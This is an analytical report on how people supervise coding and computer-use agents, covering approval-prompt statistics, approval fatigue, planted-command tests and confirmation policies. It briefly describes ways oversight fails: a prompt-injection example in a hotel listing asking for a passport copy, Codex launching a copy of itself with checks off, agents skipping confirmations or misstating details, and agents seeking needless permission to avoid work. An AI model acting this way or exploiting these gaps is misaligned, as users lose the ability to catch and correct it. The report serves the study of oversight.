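Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 18, 2026) gives detailed figures on how people supervise agents. The researchers had whole sessions from Claude Code, so they could follow a task from beginning to end and compare new users with experienced ones. They also had a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other businesses use to build their own agents, but they could not connect these calls into sessions. Privacy rules also kept them from reading the underlying conversations, so they had Claude classify details such as the complexity of a task and whether a person was involved.

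Long stretches of unattended work were rare in interactive sessions. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user, and the median was about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat. So the argument from overnight work, though sound, applied to very little of what people were doing in Claude Code that winter.

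Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some of it may only reflect users taking time to change the settings, since Claude Code asked for approval by default.

Another explanation is that the experienced users were different from the start. The analysis covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had to average about five a day for five months. People who use an agent that heavily may have always disliked approval prompts. The curve compares users with different amounts of experience, so it can't show how much any one person changed.

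In an August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. This figure and the February study's don't establish a trend, because the February study counted sessions that ran without manual approval rather than sessions that began in a particular mode. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, so someone who once exempted `npm test` counts the same as someone who has switched off every check.

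Broad allow rules are a less visible way to turn prompts off. In the August figures, 49.5% of active command-line users had, as of June 2026, created a rule that let some shell command run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly equivalent. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, many people who appeared to be approving commands had given Claude Code a way to run almost anything. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" had exempted every command beginning with `python`. One person's rules let Codex start a second copy of itself with all checks off.

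Both companies published these figures while arguing to replace manual approval, so they had a reason to choose numbers that made manual approval look bad. The February study is less open to this suspicion because it presented the spread of automatic approval as mostly good news.

### Monitoring or inattention

In the February study, experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

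The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported from the same numbers that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubled with experience, but only to about one turn in eleven. Judging whether that is too low requires knowing how many turns went wrong.

Interruption rates are also hard to interpret because they may reflect the quality of the agent's work and the difficulty of the task as well as the person's vigilance. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats that decline as a good sign because the agent needed less help, but it also treats the higher rate among experienced customers as a good sign because they seemed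 to be paying attention. Both readings may be correct, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

The study's charts also group interruptions by user experience and task complexity, not by whether manual approval was on. At 750 sessions of experience, more than half of sessions still involved some manual approval. The extra interruptions could have come largely from those sessions, so they may be weak evidence of how closely people watch an agent that never asks for approval.

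Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the reason people gave for stopping it. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that the person had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Preventing a dangerous action is not on the list, perhaps because it was too rare or because people did not notice such actions in time. The figures support the idea that watching can replace prompts as a way to correct the agent, but offer almost no evidence that it can do so as a way to prevent harm.

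On the public interface, people were less involved in more complex work. They appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic considers these figures upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. It suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but mistaken plans are also hardest to spot from outside when tasks are complex.

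About 8,000 of the calls in that sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. A person who only watches the agent will usually notice these actions too late to stop them.

The agent itself sometimes stops to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most often it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 11% of cases it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Some oversight therefore remains when a user turns off the prompts, but it depends on the model deciding to ask, which it may not do if it has misunderstood its task or is following hostile instructions.

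Independent evidence is mixed. In the surveys by Wu and colleagues and by Salerno and colleagues, most respondents said that they watch or interrupt their agents. Those answers support Anthropic's interpretation, though people tend to overstate how closely they pay attention. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that GitHub projects accepted 91.5% of the changes proposed by Claude Code, 87.1% of those from Codex, and 61.3% of those from Devin. A high rate might mean that people examined the work and liked it, but Amplifying cautions that where few changes had an outside human reviewer, it means that the agent merged its own work. Some of the counts are estimates from public traces and can shift by 30 to 40% between runs.

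The evidence is consistent with a real change in how experienced users supervise agents, and clearly not all of them have stopped paying attention. Usage logs can't show whether these users catch as much as they would by approving each action. Measuring that would require an experiment in which researchers plant faults in sessions without approval prompts and count how many the users stop in time. The answer also depends on how much users caught when they had the prompts, since someone who approved everything without reading it lost very little by turning them off.

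## Why people stop reading approval prompts

When Anthropic explained how it had built auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they repeat. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI company Perplexity has named the same weakness. Approval fatigue can lead to rubber-stamping, where people approve actions without examining them.

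Fatigue is only one reason people approve prompts quickly. Some people no longer notice repeated prompts. Others look at them but don't expect to find a problem, or have concluded that reading them takes more time than it saves. And some read the command carefully but cannot tell whether it is dangerous. The right remedy depends on the reason. Showing fewer prompts may help someone who has stopped noticing them pay attention again, but it won't help someone who doesn't understand shell commands.

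### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often it repeats, which psychologists call habituation. Microsoft faced this problem long before coding agents existed. In Windows Vista, User Account Control took over the screen and asked for approval before a program made a system-level change, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. In *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on a Microsoft engineering blog, Fathi reported that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. Fathi wrote that Microsoft was "obviously concerned users are responding out of habit".

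A Microsoft lab study provided better evidence than the approval rate. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Microsoft then tested new designs that displayed the file's origin and highlighted verified publishers, and 83% of participants could explain the prompt. Design clearly affects how much people take in. But the new dialogs were also unfamiliar, and Fathi does not report how well people understood them after seeing a hundred, or whether they refused more of the harmful requests.

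Reducing the number of prompts in Windows Vista did not lower the approval rate. Half of all sessions included at least one prompt in Vista's first months, and a third did after the update. If people had been approving mainly because there were too many prompts, they might have approved a smaller share once there were fewer. The habit may already have formed, or the remaining prompts may have been for requests that should be approved.

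One Windows user complained of being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Users who automatically approved a Windows prompt were usually confirming their own decision, but a coding agent chooses its own commands, so automatic approval means accepting a decision that no person has made.

Some developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described the same habit with agents. They had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of preference or growing trust. If a tool offers to exempt a command because the user has approved it ten times, it may be basing a permanent rule on approvals given out of fatigue.

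*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looks for habituation in people who review code changes proposed by agents. Over time, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Among reviewers whose rate moved by at least five points, 65% became more approving and 35% less. The paper argues that the effort reviewers put into comments points to habituation rather than to learning that the agents deserved more trust. That evidence is suggestive, but agents have also been improving, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

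### Rare targets

People can miss a dangerous command even when they are trying to find one, because dangerous commands are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005. People with no special training searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Tools appeared in half of the images in one condition and in only 2%, or about 40 of 2,000, in the other. People missed significantly more tools when tools were rare, and raised fewer false alarms.

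Experts have the same problem. In a later study, radiologists read 100 breast-screening cases, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also mixed these cases into a hospital's normal workload over many months, so that cancers were about as rare as usual. In the normal workload, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the test cases, more than twice the rate when they read the 100 cases on their own.

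Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, barely changed. The criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target, rose by 1.8 standard deviations. That is a very large effect, though smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias.

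The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps confirming how rare the targets are. Developers get similar feedback from an agent, because each approved command that runs without visible trouble seems to confirm that approving it was correct, even if the command copied a password to someone else's server.

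Extremely rare targets may be much harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Rarity and inattention are hard to separate completely. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, people miss rare targets partly because rarity makes the task dull.

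All of these experiments used pictures. An approval prompt usually contains one command, with little to search through, so the miss rates may not apply. The shift in criterion probably applies to some degree, because it concerns how readily a person decides that nothing is wrong. A developer who has approved 400 harmless commands in a row will tend to find an innocent explanation for a strange one.

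### When reading costs more than it saves

Approving without reading can also be a sensible use of time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports how 12 regular users of generative AI said they decided what to check. They checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, or the AI had done well before. Some knew they were skipping checks, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness.

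The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer sees 100 approval prompts a day for 250 working days, or 25,000 a year. One in 500 is for a harmful command, which makes 50 a year. Reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds, and a careful reader catches 90% of the harmful commands and never refuses a harmless one.

| What the developer reads | Hours a year | Harmful commands caught, of 50 | Share of prompts approved |
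| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Every prompt | 104 | 45 | 99.82% |
| A random tenth | 10.4 | 4 or 5 | 99.98% |
| The riskiest-looking tenth, if it contains 40 of the 50 | 10.4 | 36 | 99.86% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Reading every approval prompt takes 25 minutes a day. Catching one harmful command takes about 2.3 hours of reading, which is worthwhile only if the average harmful command would take longer than that to fix. Reading a random tenth of the prompts doesn't improve this ratio, because it reduces the number of harmful commands caught as much as the time spent. But a developer who can tell at a glance that `git push` deserves more attention than `ls` might get most of the benefit in a tenth of the time. Skipping most prompts therefore looks quite reasonable, provided that dangerous commands are easy to recognize.

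The average can mislead, though. Suppose 49 of the 50 harmful commands would each take an hour to repair, and the other would delete a customer database and take 500 hours to repair. Reading everything would then save 494 hours a year on average, far more than the 104 it takes. But until the database command comes up, the developer sees 104 hours of reading prevent only 44 hours of repairs, so reading seems like a waste of time. Much of the loss from that command may also fall on the employer or the customers, so skipping the reading can save the developer time at their expense.

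A catch rate of 90% is also generous. If the developer caught only 27%, as the players did with the rarest items, a year of reading would stop 13 or 14 harmful commands, with almost eight hours of reading for each.

### Commands that people cannot judge

Reading an approval prompt helps only if it contains the information needed to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares how agents present their requests and finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Some products have shown even less, asking only whether to allow "this action". Products generally use more informative displays, such as a preview of changed lines or an outline of a plan, for file edits and plans, not for individual commands.

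In the invoice repair, the user can read `npm install luxon` in a second. But the prompt does not show whether the package is genuine or what its installation scripts do, and the user cannot find out in 15 seconds.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports falling into both groups. One prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which reveals little about what the script will do. The reports can't show how often uninformative prompts lead to harm, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong, but some users were harmed even though they had kept the prompts on.

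*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that careful approval requires users to judge each step as an expert in the task would, follow a plan with many steps, remember earlier actions and foresee side effects, all while doing their own work. The prompt also shows users the agent's choice before they have formed a view, and people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it first.

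Asking this developer to concentrate harder would achieve little. A prompt that listed the files a command would delete, or the address it would send data to, might help. For a command like `python3 setup.py`, though, the program showing the prompt would first have to work out what the script does.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

The invented example also gives a way to test what Anthropic's 93% means. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *f* the share of harmless prompts that the person refuses, and *m* the share of harmful prompts that the person approves. Then:

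approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p* × *m*

In the example, *p* is 1 in 500 and *f* is zero. A careful reader who misses 10% of the harmful commands approves 99.82% of prompts, while someone who reads nothing approves 100%. A slight change in how often people refuse harmless commands would hide this difference of 0.18 percentage points.

By this standard, 93% is low. A developer who approved 93% of 25,000 prompts would refuse 1,750 of them, though only 50 in the example were harmful. Either Claude Code proposes harmful commands far more often than the example assumes, or developers refuse most of them for other reasons. The second explanation fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers more often stepped in to correct a misunderstanding than to stop a risky command. We can't tell from the overall approval rate whether the commands people refuse include the dangerous ones.

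The average approval rate also hides differences between users. If 35% of users refused one prompt in five and the rest refused none, the overall rate would still be 93%, assuming everyone saw the same number of prompts. The users who refused none, nearly two thirds of the total, could be rubber-stamping every prompt.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Refusals may have fallen by more than half because people stopped paying attention, Claude made fewer mistakes, the mix of prompts changed, or Anthropic counted differently. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says that an approval rate this high suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively".

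Its stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently aren't generally reluctant to say no. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command like `npm test`, and rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for changes. The difference is consistent with people reading plans and ignoring commands, but also with people reading both and finding that the commands are usually fine.

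### Planting a dangerous command

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

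Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the worked example, a developer who refused at the testers' average rate would stop about 7 of the 50 harmful commands.

This is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the approval rate, though Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not touch their own projects, so they had little reason to read closely. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

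Fatigue within a session can't be the main cause of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts without reading them from other work, seen no point in reading, or failed to understand the command. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but part of it may come from differences between testers. Someone who reads every prompt works more slowly and may never reach the fiftieth, so the group tested late could have contained more people who clicked quickly from the start. The vendor could rule this out by choosing at random, before each session, which prompt to replace, and counting everyone who dropped out before reaching it. Anthropic's account does not mention doing this.

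### Checking an agent's finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people more time and a more complete view of the agent's work. Each participant had a coding agent write six Python functions. Before handing over the code, they could read, run and edit it, or question the agent. Two functions were correct, and two had a visible fault that made automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

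Participants easily spotted the visible faults, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Rarity cannot explain this result, because four of every six functions were faulty. The participants also hadn't been worn out by answering hundreds of prompts. Many did check the code, but with generic tests that could not expose the defect. Some produced evidence of the defect but misread it. Programming skill seems to have mattered, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people can apparently get used to working with agents without getting better at checking their work.

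A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the result holds up, people review an agent's work carefully right after an obvious mistake, but become less careful after a single success.

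The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate, typing and cursor movement, which might have helped detect inattention automatically. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably separated the people who resolved a defect from those who missed it, but typing did. People who resolved the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so a tool that took clicks and keystrokes as signs of careful supervision would tend to rate the wrong group as more careful. Those who resolved the defect also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code.

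### People watching computer-use agents

Supervision looks somewhat more effective in studies of computer-use agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. This was largely because they were cautious, often ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

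With that much caution in everyday use, an agent would save little work because the person would keep stopping it. Participants also narrowed their attention to the agent's behavior. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites using four different strategies. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct visible problems. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's ability to intervene to the same degree. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that their judgment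 was needed. More involvement did not by itself improve oversight, and a person who approves every click may be no more likely to recognize one that needs their judgment.

### Measuring attention in ordinary work

None of these experiments measured how developers answer prompts in their own projects, where a mistake has consequences. Using the study of radiologists as a model, a company could, with developers' consent, occasionally insert a harmful-looking command that cannot run and count how many developers refuse it. It would also need to insert harmless commands that look unusual, since otherwise a developer who refuses everything strange would score perfectly while blocking useful work. The two kinds of test together would estimate *m* and *f* separately, whereas the approval rate combines them.

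Response times would help show whether people read the prompts. A person who approves a long command in half a second has not read it, although one who takes two minutes may have been doing something else. Researchers could also ask people right afterward what they had just approved, as Microsoft did with Vista's prompts.

Planted commands raise the detection rate they are meant to measure, because people find more targets when targets are more common. In the worked example, a developer sees about one harmful command a week, so planting one a week would double the number. Planting fewer would affect the developer less, but a usable estimate would then require many developers or many months.

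Telling developers which planted commands they missed would change their behavior further, probably for the better. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed, although practice may explain some of the gain. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies planted targets as a remedy for missing rare targets, but notes that the problem has been hard to fix. To measure ordinary attention, a company would have to withhold the results from developers for a while, even though those results might help them catch the next dangerous command.

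## Confirmation in browser and desktop agents

An approval prompt for `git push` shows the user what is about to happen, but a computer-use agent has no such command to show. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the model receives a screenshot and replies with actions, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text, and a program performs them and sends back a new screenshot. If the program asked for approval of every action, the user would see little more than a pair of coordinates. A click at the same point might open a photo of a hotel room on one page and pay for the room on the next. The page can also change while the user is deciding, so one of OpenAI's code samples checks again, just before clicking, that the button has not moved.

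Browser and desktop agents also take many more actions. Sherwood News reported that in OpenAI's demonstrations, the early browser agent Operator took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz and 146 to work out the refund on a canceled order. At five seconds per prompt, approving every step of the quiz would take a user almost 13 minutes, probably longer than doing the quiz themselves.

Newer agents can work in fewer, larger steps, but these steps are no easier to approve. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write short programs that operate the screen, and one program can combine many clicks. The user would then have to judge a script whose effect still depends on the page.

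Developers let the agent click freely but train it to stop and ask before consequential steps, such as paying, sending or deleting. OpenAI calls these stops confirmations. The model therefore helps decide when to consult the person, whereas in a coding agent the program decides. A program that receives only click coordinates can't tell "Pay now" from "Next page", so the model has to recognize which clicks are consequential. If it misreads the page, it may act without asking.

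A developer who knows the page in advance can put the check back in the program. In one of OpenAI's examples, the program allows screenshots and left clicks inside a single named control and rejects everything else. This works for a company's internal form, but nobody can write such rules for the whole web.

### Operator

Anthropic pioneered computer use with a beta program in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in its own browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how the company decided which steps needed human involvement.

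OpenAI sorted tasks, and the actions within them, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase, but only the last step needs a safeguard. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to sending emails and deleting calendar events. It trained Operator to refuse some tasks, including stock trades and other banking transactions.

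Two other safeguards involved the user more directly. In the first, takeover mode, the user took control of the browser to enter a password or payment details, and OpenAI said Operator did not collect or screenshot what they typed. This kept the password from the model, but the agent then continued working in the signed-in account.

In watch mode, which applied to sites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This put the user on the loop and checked that they were present, but it could not check that they were paying attention.

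OpenAI tested how often the model made mistakes by running it without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected user tasks. The model made 13 errors, 8 of which were easy to reverse within minutes. The other 5 were an email sent to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so the estimate seems to depend on people catching nearly every mistake they are asked about. If Operator's users did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, of whom only 13.6% refused the planted command, confirmations would stop about one mistake in eight. Operator's users would probably do better, because confirmations are less frequent than command prompts, so people should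 be less likely to approve them out of habit, and "Would you like me to send it?" is easier to understand than a shell command. But a user who has forgotten which day the medication is due won't notice the wrong date.

Early users also wanted Operator to ask for help at different times than it did. Futurism quoted one who found it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask "when it clearly needed to".

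### From ChatGPT agent to the cloud browser

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a terminal in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI promised that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once the agent was in a sensitive place, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task.

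AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent could in some cases continue if it asked for feedback and got none. The entry separately lists checkout as a step that needed the user's input.

Users could also schedule tasks to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warned against open-ended requests like "Check my email and handle everything." With a request that broad, neither the agent nor the user can easily tell which actions the user has authorized.

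OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, let the agent work in the user's own browsing session. It could use sites where the user had already signed in, so it often had no reason to stop for a password. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode for people who did not want this, in which the agent could not enter any account without specific approval. A bad click can do much less harm in a browser not signed in to anything. Atlas also prevented the agent from downloading files or installing extensions, and paused on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

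Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets the user choose between having Claude ask before acting and letting it act without asking.

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes separate permissions for visiting a website and for taking consequential actions on it. By default, ChatGPT asks before using a new site. Users can instead have it review the address and ask only if the site seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. Under every setting, ChatGPT is still supposed to ask before confirming a booking or making a payment.

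To sign in, the user now enters the password in a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser, where the model cannot see it. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The session stays signed in for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so one sign-in can work like a saved permission.

A cloud browser task can continue after the user closes the computer, so continuous watching can't serve as a safeguard. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but its other actions go unobserved unless the user returns to check. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the agent sometimes asked the user to take over when a frozen interface made that impossible.

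### When to ask

OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own computer-use agents has more precise rules. The user must personally take the final step of changing a password or getting past a browser's security warning. The agent must always ask immediately before deleting data, sending a message, confirming a financial transaction or installing new software. For some other steps, including uploading a file or logging in to a site the user named, permission in the original request is enough.

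The guide also tells developers to have the agent do as much safe work as it can and ask for confirmation only when the risky action is next. By then the price, the recipient or the list of files is on the screen, so the person can see exactly what they are being asked to approve. But the agent has already made most of the choices, and a person looking at a completed checkout page may not want to start again.

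Personal data is an exception to the rule about waiting until the last step to ask. The guide treats typing it into a form as sending it, because a website can record what someone types before they press a button. An agent must therefore ask before filling in a passport number, unless the user has already approved that specific use. For some tools that websites provide to ChatGPT, OpenAI is stricter and requires the agent to ask right before sending sensitive data, even if the user has approved the task.

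### How often the agents ask

Since Operator's release, OpenAI has tested whether its agents ask for confirmation when they should. The first test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It measured recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asked for it. OpenAI repeated the test in May 2025, when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3 (OpenAI, 2025). Later results may not come from the same test.

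| Agent or model | All confirmations | Financial transactions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | not reported |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 93% | 98% |

The rates have hardly changed, although the models improved greatly over the same period. Small differences mean little, since OpenAI first published scores of 92% and 94% for the two versions of Operator, then gave them 90.8% and 92.1% in the ChatGPT agent results. OpenAI also said that the test underestimated ChatGPT agent because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test, so grading errors may explain some of the remaining gap.

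Confirmation scores are higher than average for payments and other high-stakes steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on payments, which means it failed to ask for confirmation before roughly one in 50 test payments.

Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be useless. OpenAI treats needless asking as a fault, and with GPT-5.6 it introduced a test environment for agents that avoid work by seeking permission they do not need. It used the environment to test whether another model could detect this behavior, so the results do not show how often users get unnecessary questions. Without that rate, it is hard to tell whether an agent with higher recall has better judgment or just asks more.

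OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more useful test, which measures what happens to the task in simulated office work with email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but every task could be completed safely. It ran each model with and without the written policy on when the agent should ask for confirmation.

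| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes and about four fifths of its unauthorized transactions. It made little difference overall for Astra, which was already much more careful without it. Astra's caution is good for users, but it means that more of the safeguard lies in behavior learned in training and less in a text that people can read and edit. The policy also did little to prevent data leaks, perhaps because sending a file to the wrong place looks less like a decision than making a payment does.

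OpenAI includes the text of its confirmation policy in the instructions that ChatGPT's model receives, and developers can adapt the policy for their own products. When OpenAI first offered Operator's model to developers, in March 2025, it warned that letting them change the model's instructions made it easier to get the model to do things OpenAI prohibits.

### Booking a trip

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there for May 12 to 15, spend no more than $1,200, and email the details to Ana. The job might take 150 clicks and keystrokes. In the table, the stops for sign-in and website access follow ChatGPT's cloud browser, and the others follow OpenAI's guide for developers.

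| Step | Does the agent stop? | What could go wrong |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1. Open a travel site | yes, for access to a new site | the site is a reseller with high fees |
| 2. Search for flights | no | the agent selects May 2 |
| 3. Choose a fare | no | the cheapest fare allows no changes |
| 4. Sign in | yes, the user enters the password | the session stays open for later tasks |
| 5. Enter passport details | yes, before typing | the form belongs to a different company |
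| 6. Click through the extras | no | the agent leaves a preselected insurance box checked |
| 7. Pay for the flight | yes | the user misses the wrong date |
| 8. Choose a hotel and pay | yes, before paying | the rooms left cost too much |
| 9. Email Ana | yes | the address belongs to another Ana |

The person answers six times instead of 150, and the agent stops before every payment. But the agent does not stop at steps 2, 3 and 6, where the mistakes happen, and the person's best chance to catch them is when it stops for the payment at step 7.

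Whether users catch an agent's mistake when asked to confirm an action depends on what the question contains. The model that made the mistake also writes the question. If it selected May 2 by mistake, it may still generate the question "Shall I pay $410 for the flight on May 12?" The user will say yes, since May 12 is the right date. Only someone who reads the checkout page will see the error. A confirmation that copied the date and price directly from the page would be safer than one that relied on the model's summary.

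A user can also approve actions that are reasonable individually but not in combination. For example, the user might approve a nonrefundable $700 flight and then learn that the cheapest room costs $650, which puts the trip over budget. OpenAI's guide allows an agent to group risky actions into one question if they are imminent and well defined. The agent could therefore bring both bookings to the last page of checkout and ask about them together. The user would see the total before paying for either, but the fare might expire before they answer.

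Missed confirmations are the other risk. The stops at steps 5, 7, 8 and 9 happen only if the model identifies the step as consequential. In testing, GPT-5.6 Sol requested confirmation before 98% of payments and 93% of other actions. At those rates, and if misses are independent, the model would stop all four times in about 83% of trips. In the other 17% it would skip at least one confirmation, though this does no harm if the action was correct.

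A website may also try to manipulate the agent, for example with text in a hotel listing telling it to send a copy of the user's passport to "secure" the room. Under OpenAI's guide, on-screen instructions never count as the user's permission, and an agent that finds something suspicious should stop and ask. This again depends on the model noticing, and an attacker will try to make the request look like an ordinary part of the booking.

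### Agents that are always on

When an agent finishes booking a trip, the user can check what it booked. Personal agents may run for months with standing responsibilities and access to the user's mail and files. Many of their actions respond to a message that arrived overnight rather than to anything the user asked for that day.

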